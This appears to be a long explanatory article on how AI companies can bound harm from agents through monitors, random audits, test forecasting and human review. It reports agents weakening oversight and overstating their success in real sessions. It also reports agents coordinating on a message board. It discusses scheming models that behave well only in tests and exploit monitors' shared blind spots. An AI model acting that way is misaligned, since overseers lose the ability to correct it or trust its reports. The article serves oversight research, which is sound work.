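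That comes to 150,000 audits a week. At 45 minutes each, OpenAI's lower figure for checking a suspicious record, they would take 112,500 hours, or the full working week of about 2,800 people. The audits would probably find only about three of the 1,000 harmful transcripts. If the auditors recognised only half of the harmful transcripts they read, the company would need about 5,600 people for the same 95% chance of finding one.

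The result varies enormously with how common the missed harm is:

| Harmful transcripts missed per week | Share to audit at random | Audits per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 47.5 million | 890,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 13 million | 240,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150,000 | 2,800 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1,500 | 28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 150 | 3 |

Three people could find a problem that affects one transcript in 50, but no company could hire enough people to find the only bad transcript this way. If its auditors recognised only half of the harm they read, even reading every transcript would give them at most a 50% chance of finding it.

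If a typical transcript covers only a few minutes of an agent's work, a reviewer might audit it in five minutes instead of 45, which would reduce the number of reviewers needed from 2,800 to about 310. But faster reading would probably lower *a*, especially for harm that a reviewer can find only by checking the code or the data.

A company could also spread the audits over a year. If 1,000 harmful transcripts got past the monitors every week, 150,000 audits over that year would still give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about 2,900 audits a week, which would take 54 people. But the response delay would be longer. The first discovery would come after about four months on average, and by then about 17,000 harmful transcripts would have got past the monitors. Whether that is acceptable depends on what those transcripts contain.

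### When copies fail together

The calculations so far treat attempts as independent, but two tendencies make failures cluster. Copies of one model share the same weights, so they tend to make similar choices in similar situations. A monitor that misses a certain kind of harm once will also probably miss it again.

In an extreme case, a monitor always catches nine of ten equally common kinds of harm and never catches the tenth, so its average catch rate is 90%. If ten copies choose among the ten kinds independently, the earlier figures hold. If they all choose the same kind, the monitor either catches every attempt, with probability 90%, or misses every one, with probability 10%. The chance that at least one goes undetected then falls from 65% to 10%, but the chance that all ten go undetected rises from one in ten billion to one in ten.

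Clustering also removes the limit of 0.11 undetected successes. That limit depends on the monitor eventually detecting an attempt, and in the clustered case there is a 10% chance that it never does. The expected number of undetected successes is then 100 with 1,000 attempts and 100,000 with a million. So the total number of attempts matters if the monitor has a complete blind spot and the model's harmful actions fall within it. A company can't rule this out by measuring the average catch rate, however carefully it does so.

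Random audits are more valuable in a monitor's blind spot than the original formula suggests. There *r* is zero, so the catch rate is *qa*. With perfect auditors, about a million harmful actions would pass before the first discovery if *q* were one in a million, and about 330 if *q* were 0.3%. Random audits add almost nothing to the average catch rate, but they may be the only way to eventually discover a kind of harm the monitor can't see.

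Adding a different monitor should also help if it has different blind spots. A commenter from OpenAI, in the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, says the company checks every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, both miss only 1%. Real monitors would both miss more than that if they tend to make the same mistakes.

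Studies of other tasks suggest that the overlap could be large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

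The same researchers simulated a job market in which each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. With real models, about 20% got none. Twenty monitors that all pass the same harmful action would fail in much the same way as 20 firms that all reject the same applicant.

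*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of harmful actions, and their misses are as strongly correlated as the models' forecasting errors. Both would miss about 8% of harmful actions, so adding the second monitor would raise the catch rate from 90% to only about 92%, compared with 99% if their misses were independent.

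These studies mostly tested older models, using exam questions, CVs and forecasts, so they don't measure how often two monitors miss the same sabotage. The problem may be getting worse, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. A company could measure the overlap directly by giving all its monitors the same synthetic attacks and counting the attacks that every monitor misses.

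### When one detection counts against every copy

Shared weights can also help the overseers. If 1,000 human employees each try to steal once and the employer catches 90% of attempts, about 100 thefts go undetected, because catching one employee tells the employer little about the other 999. If 1,000 copies of a model each try once, catching one gives the company a reason to stop them all. At the same catch rate, the expected number of undetected thefts is about 0.11, assuming that the copies act one after another, detection of each attempt is independent, and the company stops every copy immediately after the first catch.

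Companies sometimes do respond this way. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI found new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed, paused access to the model, and then used the failures to build new tests. It did not say the model was scheming, so a company may be willing to withdraw a model on something weaker than evidence of scheming.

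Not every detection justifies such a conclusion. A copy may do something harmful because of an unusual instruction or misleading material in its task, in which case most other copies would behave normally. The company needs to find out whether the weights or the situation caused the behavior. It can give other copies the same task, but investigating lengthens the response delay, during which the other copies may still be working.

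Copies can also stop being independent because they communicate. OpenAI says that in most training and evaluation its agents are meant to stay isolated from one another, yet a message board emerged over May and June. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the later attack on Hugging Face as a multi-day effort that agents coordinated on a similar board. Agents that coordinate can make many attempts within one response delay, as in the example of 1,000 attempts. But a monitor can read their messages, and one message may expose many agents.

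### Harm that builds up slowly

How many undetected successes a company can tolerate depends on the type of harm. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This requires that the AI can't quickly corrupt its training or seize resources. In such a situation, if the AI starts behaving badly, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

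Christiano states this mathematically. Let ρ be the most value that a single decision can gain or lose, *T* the total number of decisions, and *k* the latency, which is the number of decisions that pass before training can take account of a given one. Then ρ*k* is the total damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect. He wants the AI's total performance to fall short of a well-behaved model's by at most a constant multiple of ρ*k*√*T*.

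The square root makes large-scale use less worrying. Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10 and retraining lags by 100 decisions, so ρ*k* is $1,000. Ignoring the constant, the bound on total losses is $10 million over 100 million decisions, or ten cents per decision. Over ten billion decisions, it is $100 million, but only one cent per decision. The total loss grows more slowly than use because the model keeps learning from its mistakes.

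This result is not guaranteed to hold for real AI systems. The standard proof applies to a class of training problems simpler than those of neural networks, and Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks. The argument also depends on overseers being able to tell good decisions from bad ones. He warns that even in a low-stakes world things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". In the catch-rate formula, *a* would then be close to zero, and neither a larger sample nor faster retraining would help.

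Where people can recognise the harm, a small sample works well against a plan that needs many steps. If each attempt is caught independently with probability *d* and the first detection ends the plan, the model completes *n* harmful actions with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. At a catch rate of 1%, it has a 99% chance of completing one harmful action but about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. Reading a random 0.3% of the transcripts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, as in the staffing example.

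An auditor may not recognise one small step of such a plan as harmful, because the harm becomes clear only when the auditor sees several steps together. Mint reports that Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. For gradual harm, a useful audit might cover a month of all the agents' changes to one project, which would take far longer than 45 minutes but give the auditor a better chance of seeing the pattern.

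### Harm that needs one success

The other extreme is an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. Christiano calls this a catastrophe in *Learning with catastrophes* (first published in 2016). One of his examples is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. In his model, nobody has time to review an action before the AI takes it, and a single catastrophe means failure. He judges a system by the probability of a catastrophe and how well it performs if none occurs.

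Audits after the event can't prevent the first catastrophe, so only the online part of the catch rate helps to avoid it. Suppose a system catches 90% of harmful actions but blocks only 60% before they take effect and detects the other 30% afterwards. The first attempt then has a 40% chance of causing the catastrophe. To keep the risk below 1%, the system would need at least a 99% chance of blocking a single attempt. If ten copies made independent attempts at the same time, it would need a 99.9% chance of blocking each one, and for 1,000 copies about 99.999%.

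Christiano's proposed remedy is to look for catastrophic behaviour before the AI takes on real tasks, by having a judge who can recognise such behaviour examine invented transcripts. In the simplest version, a second AI plays the environment and tries to create situations in which the first behaves catastrophically. Whenever it succeeds, the developers add the transcript to the first AI's training as something to avoid. The first AI gets a real task only after the second has failed repeatedly. Christiano thinks this approach has serious problems and would not work alone. He also notes that a powerful AI might take a catastrophic action that looks inoffensive to a human judge, and suggests that the judge be a team of people and AI systems more competent than the AI in training.

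Many harms fall between these extremes, and a harm can move from one to the other. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI systems with hiring employees. An employer can survive employees who embezzle a little money, but they might instead take control of what the employer would need to replace them. Once people depend on very many AI workers, he said, they may have no other options, and the workers could stop them from changing course.

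A company can still respond next week to money stolen this week, but it might not be able to respond at all if it loses control of its computers. A random sample that is adequate for small thefts becomes useless once an agent has permission to shut off monitoring or change who can stop it. The company would have to block such actions beforehand or withhold the permission.

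## What a clean sample can and cannot rule out

The catch-rate formula gives the probability of detecting a harmful action, assuming one occurs. Overseers usually have to reason in the other direction, because they have read some transcripts or run some tests, found nothing wrong, and want to know how much harm there could still be.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the share of all transcripts that contain harm. If auditors read *n* transcripts chosen at random, and always recognise harm when they read it, the probability that they find none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

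(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a random sample of *n* cases contains no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a sample of that size would be clean less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

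Fifty random audits a week add up to 2,600 in a year. If all of them are clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/2,600, or about 0.12%, by the rule of three. The table applies this rule to agents that produce 50 million transcripts a week, the lower estimate for Anthropic's agents.

| Clean random audits | Time needed at 50 a week | Upper bound on failure rate | Harmful transcripts still possible per week |
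|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | one week | 6% | 3 million |
| 2,600 | one year | 0.12% | 58,000 |
| 100,000 | 38 years | 0.003% | 1,500 |
| 3 million | 1,150 years | 0.0001% | 50 |

The true rate may be zero, so the upper bound should not be read as an estimate. A small clean sample gives a high bound even when the true rate is low. Drug regulators use the same rule to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make some side effects look more common than they are.

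The rule also assumes that the auditors miss nothing. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises that when a drug trial reports no serious side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If auditors recognise only half of the harm they read, 2,600 clean audits count as 1,300 and the bound doubles to 0.23%. If they never recognise a certain kind of harm, no number of clean audits limits how often it occurs.

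Finding one harmful transcript in the year would raise the bound only from 0.12% to about 0.18%. But the company would then know that the harm exists and have an example to investigate, which matters far more than the change in the bound.

### Cases that a monitor chose

The 50 cases a week that Anthropic's staff receive are not a random sample, so a year of clean ones would not justify a bound of 0.12%. The rule of three works only if harmful and harmless transcripts are equally likely to be sampled, and the automated stages that choose the cases are meant to select harmful ones at a higher rate.

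If those stages work well, a clean year is much stronger evidence than the rule of three implies. Suppose each harmful transcript independently has a 90% chance of being among those people read. If there were two harmful transcripts in the year, the chance that people would miss both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A clean year would therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, two or more harmful transcripts among the 2.6 billion the agents produced. After 2,600 clean random audits, there could still be as many as 3 million harmful transcripts.

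But the stronger conclusion depends entirely on the assumed 90%. The company can't estimate that figure from the clean cases, because reviewers would also see nothing wrong if the monitor were sending them the wrong transcripts. For harm in the monitor's blind spot, the true figure is zero, so a clean year puts no limit on how often that harm occurs.

Medicine has a similar problem with voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. The number of reports depends on who noticed and reported a problem, as well as on how often it occurs. The regulatory guidance described in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explicitly advises against using these reporting rates to assign frequencies to side effects.

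### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Tests before release have the same limit. If a model gives 1,000 harmless responses to 1,000 randomly chosen queries, its failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each test query.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless response 999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A single harmless response shows only that this probability isn't 100%. Measuring the probability distinguishes a query that almost never produces the behaviour from one that produces it once in 50 attempts.

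They then define two main measures of risk for a deployment of *n* queries with elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ. The *worst-query risk* is the largest of these probabilities. The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one response shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*ₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even when every query looks safe. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% but the aggregate risk is about 63%.

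Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a small test will probably not include the worst of them. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the highest values that they did see. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect the highest scores to follow the tail of a *Gumbel distribution*. In such a tail, the logarithm of *S*(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ, falls along a nearly straight line:

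log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* queries, the worst one should be near the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. They therefore set *S*(ψ) to 1/*n* and solve for ψ:

ψ = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

Converting this score back into a probability gives the forecast of the worst-query risk. The forecast of the aggregate risk uses many randomly drawn elicitation probabilities, based on the test results for ordinary queries and the fitted line for extreme ones.

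A simplified example with two points instead of ten shows how the forecast grows. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. On the fitted line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, here three-quarters. The forecast worst-query risk is then about 0.56% for 10,000 queries and 2.1% for 100,000, although no test query came close to either figure.

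To check the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They split these into test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They gave the queries to four versions of Claude, two of which had no safety training. To save computing power, in most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer rather than every possible harmful answer.

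The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some missed by far more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, a simpler baseline that assumes the scores of all the queries follow a normal distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

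A second set of experiments is more relevant to scheming. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The Gumbel forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the errors were 14 points for the Gumbel forecasts and 18 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it has real tools.

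The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think this requires only slightly more extrapolation on the same line, but nobody has checked a forecast over that range. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which ten queries happened to score highest.

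### Measuring one query more cheaply

Estimating a small elicitation probability by brute force takes many responses. A tester needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed with importance sampling, an old technique for studying rare events.

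The researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes, so that it gives harmful responses more often. They collect responses from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. A harmful response that the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give counts as one-thousandth of a response. The weighted average estimates how often the original model would fail.

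The method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses. If 500 ordinary responses were all clean, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 60 times higher.

Angell and colleagues also show that a single clean response can mislead. They gave five small models with safety training 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74%. Small changes of wording also had large effects. For example, rephrasing one request raised another model's probability of a harmful response from one in 5,000 to 45%. Careful measurement of one version of a query may therefore reveal little about another version, although estimates across many versions did predict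 the worst-case risk on versions outside the sample.

An evaluator needs the model's weights to use this method, which the developer has but most outsiders don't. The unsafe version must also misbehave in the same ways as the original, or the estimate may leave out whole kinds of failure. An AI judge decides which responses are harmful, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect. They tested single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering, and an agent that takes hundreds of steps on a task is a much harder case.

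### Failures common enough to count

This extrapolation is unnecessary when failures are common. In 2026, researchers looked for misconduct in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some sessions came from the researchers' own use of agents and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of sessions that developers had agreed to share. An AI judge read each transcript and followed a written rubric to decide whether the misconduct occurred and whether it was severe, meaning blatant or with serious consequences. The researchers ran the rubrics on 100 randomly chosen sessions, checked the cases that the judge called severe, and then revised the rubrics. A second AI model then argued for innocence in each severe case and could overturn the verdict.

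The judge found that an agent had severely weakened the review or monitoring of its work without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, and had severely overstated its success in 1.8%. Reviewers can easily find problems this common by reading transcripts at random, as in the earlier example of three reviewers and one harmful transcript in 50. A random sample of 8,600 would measure a 2% rate to within about 0.3 percentage points.

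The real uncertainty is larger than that, because the sessions were not a random sample of what coding agents do. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened oversight, and without that person the rate would have been closer to 1%. *SWE-chat* notes that its developers are early adopters who may not be typical. The judge also saw only the transcripts, which often didn't show how much damage a mistake had caused.

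Larger collections still can't rule out rare failures. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. If a failure never appeared in a random sample of that size, its rate could still be one in 7,000. A failure that occurred once in a million sessions would have only a 2% chance of appearing in the sample.

These 2% rates are evidence that agents sometimes undermine oversight in ordinary use, but not that they are scheming. A scheming model has reason to avoid common, easily noticed misconduct, so its most important failures may be the hardest to count.

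### When the model chooses the moment

The main objection to all these methods is that they assume the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet in deployment, and that the model will behave the same way in both. Jones and colleagues state these assumptions openly. They study what happens when the number of queries changes, not the kind of query.

A scheming model would deliberately break the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in deployment. It would behave well in tests, so its failure rate there could be zero however many tests the developers ran. The highest test scores would be equally uninformative, because a line fitted through the top ten would describe only how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

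Random audits of real use avoid part of this problem, because the sample comes from the work the company wants to know about. If the model can't tell which transcripts people will read, 2,600 clean audits limit how much recognisable harm it is likely to have done that year. They don't rule out that it will do more harm next year, or that it would have done more with a better opportunity.

For a scheming model, the *n* in 3/*n* should be the number of audited opportunities to do real harm, rather than the number of audited transcripts. At the invented Firm B, 20% of actions were such opportunities, so 2,600 random audits would include about 520. If all of them were clean, the firm could conclude that its agents misuse fewer than about 0.6% of their opportunities. At Firm A, also invented, only five actions in a million were opportunities, and the same number of audits would almost certainly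 include none. Firm A could be confident that harm was rare but would learn nothing about what its agents do when they can cause it.

The usual reply is that developers can make the tests more like real use. If a model can't tell a test from real work, it can't choose to misbehave only in real work, and its failure rate in the test carries over to real use. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past queries or from a small trial release. They hope past queries will represent future ones for many kinds of risk, but accept that people may adapt their queries to a new model or use it in new settings.

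Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried this on a large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When they had a copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The figure for simulated deployments was much closer to that for real conversations.

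For most kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use a web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which better engineering could reduce.

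Coding agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. To simulate OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the responses of those files and services. With no extra information, an AI judge mistook the imitation for the real session in 11.6% of paired comparisons. This rose to 49.5% when the model could consult the original session, the matching code, records of past responses and read-only copies of network services. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would be expected to make this mistake 50% of the time.

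Outsiders can do something similar without a company's private records. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, run automated tests that start with part of a real coding session and have an AI model continue it in the user's role. An AI judge compared each transcript with real ones and chose which seemed more realistic. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the original sessions, but chose scenarios that a model had invented from scratch only 29% of the time.

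These results are a good answer to the worry that models recognise tests from their format, but a weaker answer to the worry about scheming. Lim and Neo's realism comparison used only ten original sessions, and a more capable model might notice differences that their judge missed. Some of their tests also never gave the agent the intended opportunity, so a clean result in those tests was not evidence of restraint. OpenAI's graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reveal less of their intentions there.

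Even a perfectly realistic sample may be too small to reveal rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but doing that well requires knowing which conversations are risky.

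Past use is also a poor guide to what a model will do with opportunities that didn't exist before. Williams and colleagues say that their results shouldn't be taken as evidence about step changes in what a model can do. If a company gives a new model permission to approve changes to its own monitoring code, there are no earlier conversations of that kind to replay. The company could invent some, but the model might recognise them as tests.

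## How well people review long tasks

The earlier examples set *a*, an auditor's chance of recognising a harmful action when reading it, at 100% or 50% for convenience. There is little direct evidence of the real value of *a* for AI agents. The largest experiment tested people who approved commands as they worked, and they did very badly.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve each action. The company then switched several subscription plans to auto mode, an online monitor that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment the company ran before the change.

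A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one routine permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the monitor blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the monitor allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

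| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The commands that the monitor allowed matter most here, because *a* in the formula applies only to harm that gets past the monitor. Testers blocked about 5% of these commands, compared with about 15% of the commands that the monitor also blocked. If the testers and the monitor had failed independently, using both would have stopped 90.5% of the commands. Together they stopped 89.6%, barely more than the monitor alone.

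Testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them early in a session.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless, so that figure alone is not evidence of carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't agree to everything. But by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

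The 13.6% figure is not a reliable measure of human review in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. It did not report how many harmless commands the monitor blocked in the experiment, and a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers had no project of their own at stake, so they may have cared less than a developer whose files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

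Approving a prompt in the middle of other work is also very different from an audit, where a specialist opens a transcript because something looked wrong. The 13.6% is therefore better evidence about systems in which the user is the last check than about the 50 cases a week that Anthropic's staff receive. Specialists make mistakes too, and the Indian Express reports that METR, which studies AI risks, lists a human reviewer wrongly clearing an action among the ways a monitoring system can fail. The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas a scheming model would have reason to choose something less obvious.

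Records of real use are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting data from a live database. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they review those changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

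### How attention declines

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna et al., 2025) describes his experiment, in which observers watched a clock hand move round a plain white background and had to report the occasional double jump. Their accuracy fell steeply in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that.

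Mackworth reported in 1948 that people's vigilance declines during long tasks, and *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling users to check each command carefully is therefore unlikely to help much, but short shifts might.

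Psychologists still disagree about what exactly declines. *Signal detection theory* separates an observer's sensitivity (how well they can tell a target from a harmless item) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report a target). An observer with a stricter criterion reports fewer targets but also raises fewer false alarms. An observer who loses sensitivity misses more targets with no drop in false alarms, or raises more false alarms.

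A 1995 meta-analysis covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell during the task in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that many such tasks produce too few false alarms to support this conclusion. Suppose an observer sees 200 harmless items and has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on each, so they usually raise none. If the observer becomes stricter about what counts as a target, they miss more targets, but the number of false alarms can't visibly fall. The experimenter therefore mistakes the extra misses for a loss of sensitivity.

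Thomson and colleagues tested this by adding harmless items that resembled the targets, which made false alarms common enough to measure. They compared responses to the targets and the lookalikes, and found that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Other researchers disputed their methods. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are probably artefacts, but that not all of them should be dismissed. More recent studies also attribute part of the decline to lapses, in which the observer stops attending altogether.

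The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A reviewer whose criterion for flagging has become too strict might do better if it were easier to flag a doubtful case without proving it was harmful, while one who has stopped paying attention probably needs a rest.

Mackworth's observers had to catch a brief event, whereas a permission prompt or a transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer finishes. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about X-rays and scans, which remain in view until the doctor moves on. Research on how people search images for rare targets is therefore a closer comparison for reviewing AI agents.

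### Why people miss rare targets

Starting in 2005, Wolfe and colleagues studied how often people miss targets that rarely appear, in tasks such as searching images of luggage for weapons. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In later experiments, people also tended to miss rare targets more often when searching for letters, road hazards and tumours.

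Training does not stop people from missing rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time looking at images without cancer.

People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, or because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to wandering attention.

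These findings suggest that random audits would need even more staff. In the earlier staffing example, the company needed 2,800 full-time reviewers for a 95% chance of finding at least one case of harm that the monitors had missed. If reviewers missed 30% of the harm they read, it would need about 4,000. The real miss rate could well be higher, because only one transcript in 50,000 contained such harm, which is 500 times rarer than the rarest targets in Wolfe's experiment. The miss rate could also rise as agents become better behaved, since reviewers would have even less reason to expect harm.

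A good monitor makes reviewers more likely to recognise each harmful transcript, because harmful transcripts make up a larger share of what they read. Suppose five of 10,000 transcripts are harmful and the monitor sends reviewers 100, including four of the five. The harmful share rises from 0.05% to 4%. The catch-rate formula leaves out this effect because it treats *a* as a fixed number.

Most other attempts to help people find rare targets have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Showing searchers which parts of an image they hadn't looked at made no difference, and making them wait before answering did not solve the problem. Filming them improved their overall performance, but they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. Adding a second searcher helped in one study but not in another.

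One research team removed the effect by asking people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. But the effect came back when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. An auditor could similarly name the most suspicious step in every transcript, but someone would still have to decide which of those steps were harmful.

### Planted test cases

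The best-supported remedy is to plant known targets among the real cases. Airports do this with a system that inserts false images of guns or explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags, and screeners are then told that the image was a test. The system is mainly used to train staff and monitor their performance, but planted cases may also help people find real targets.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in a block or spread through the session. Both arrangements improved detection in the ordinary trials, and false alarms remained rare. In a later experiment with 32 people and two possible targets, planted cases raised the detection rate from 68% to about 76%.

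When 160 people looked for either a T or an O, planting only one of the letters improved detection of that letter but not of the other. Eye tracking showed that people didn't examine more of the image overall, but at first they looked more at shapes resembling the letter that the researchers had planted most often, which may explain the difference. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted cases work by making a target seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit.

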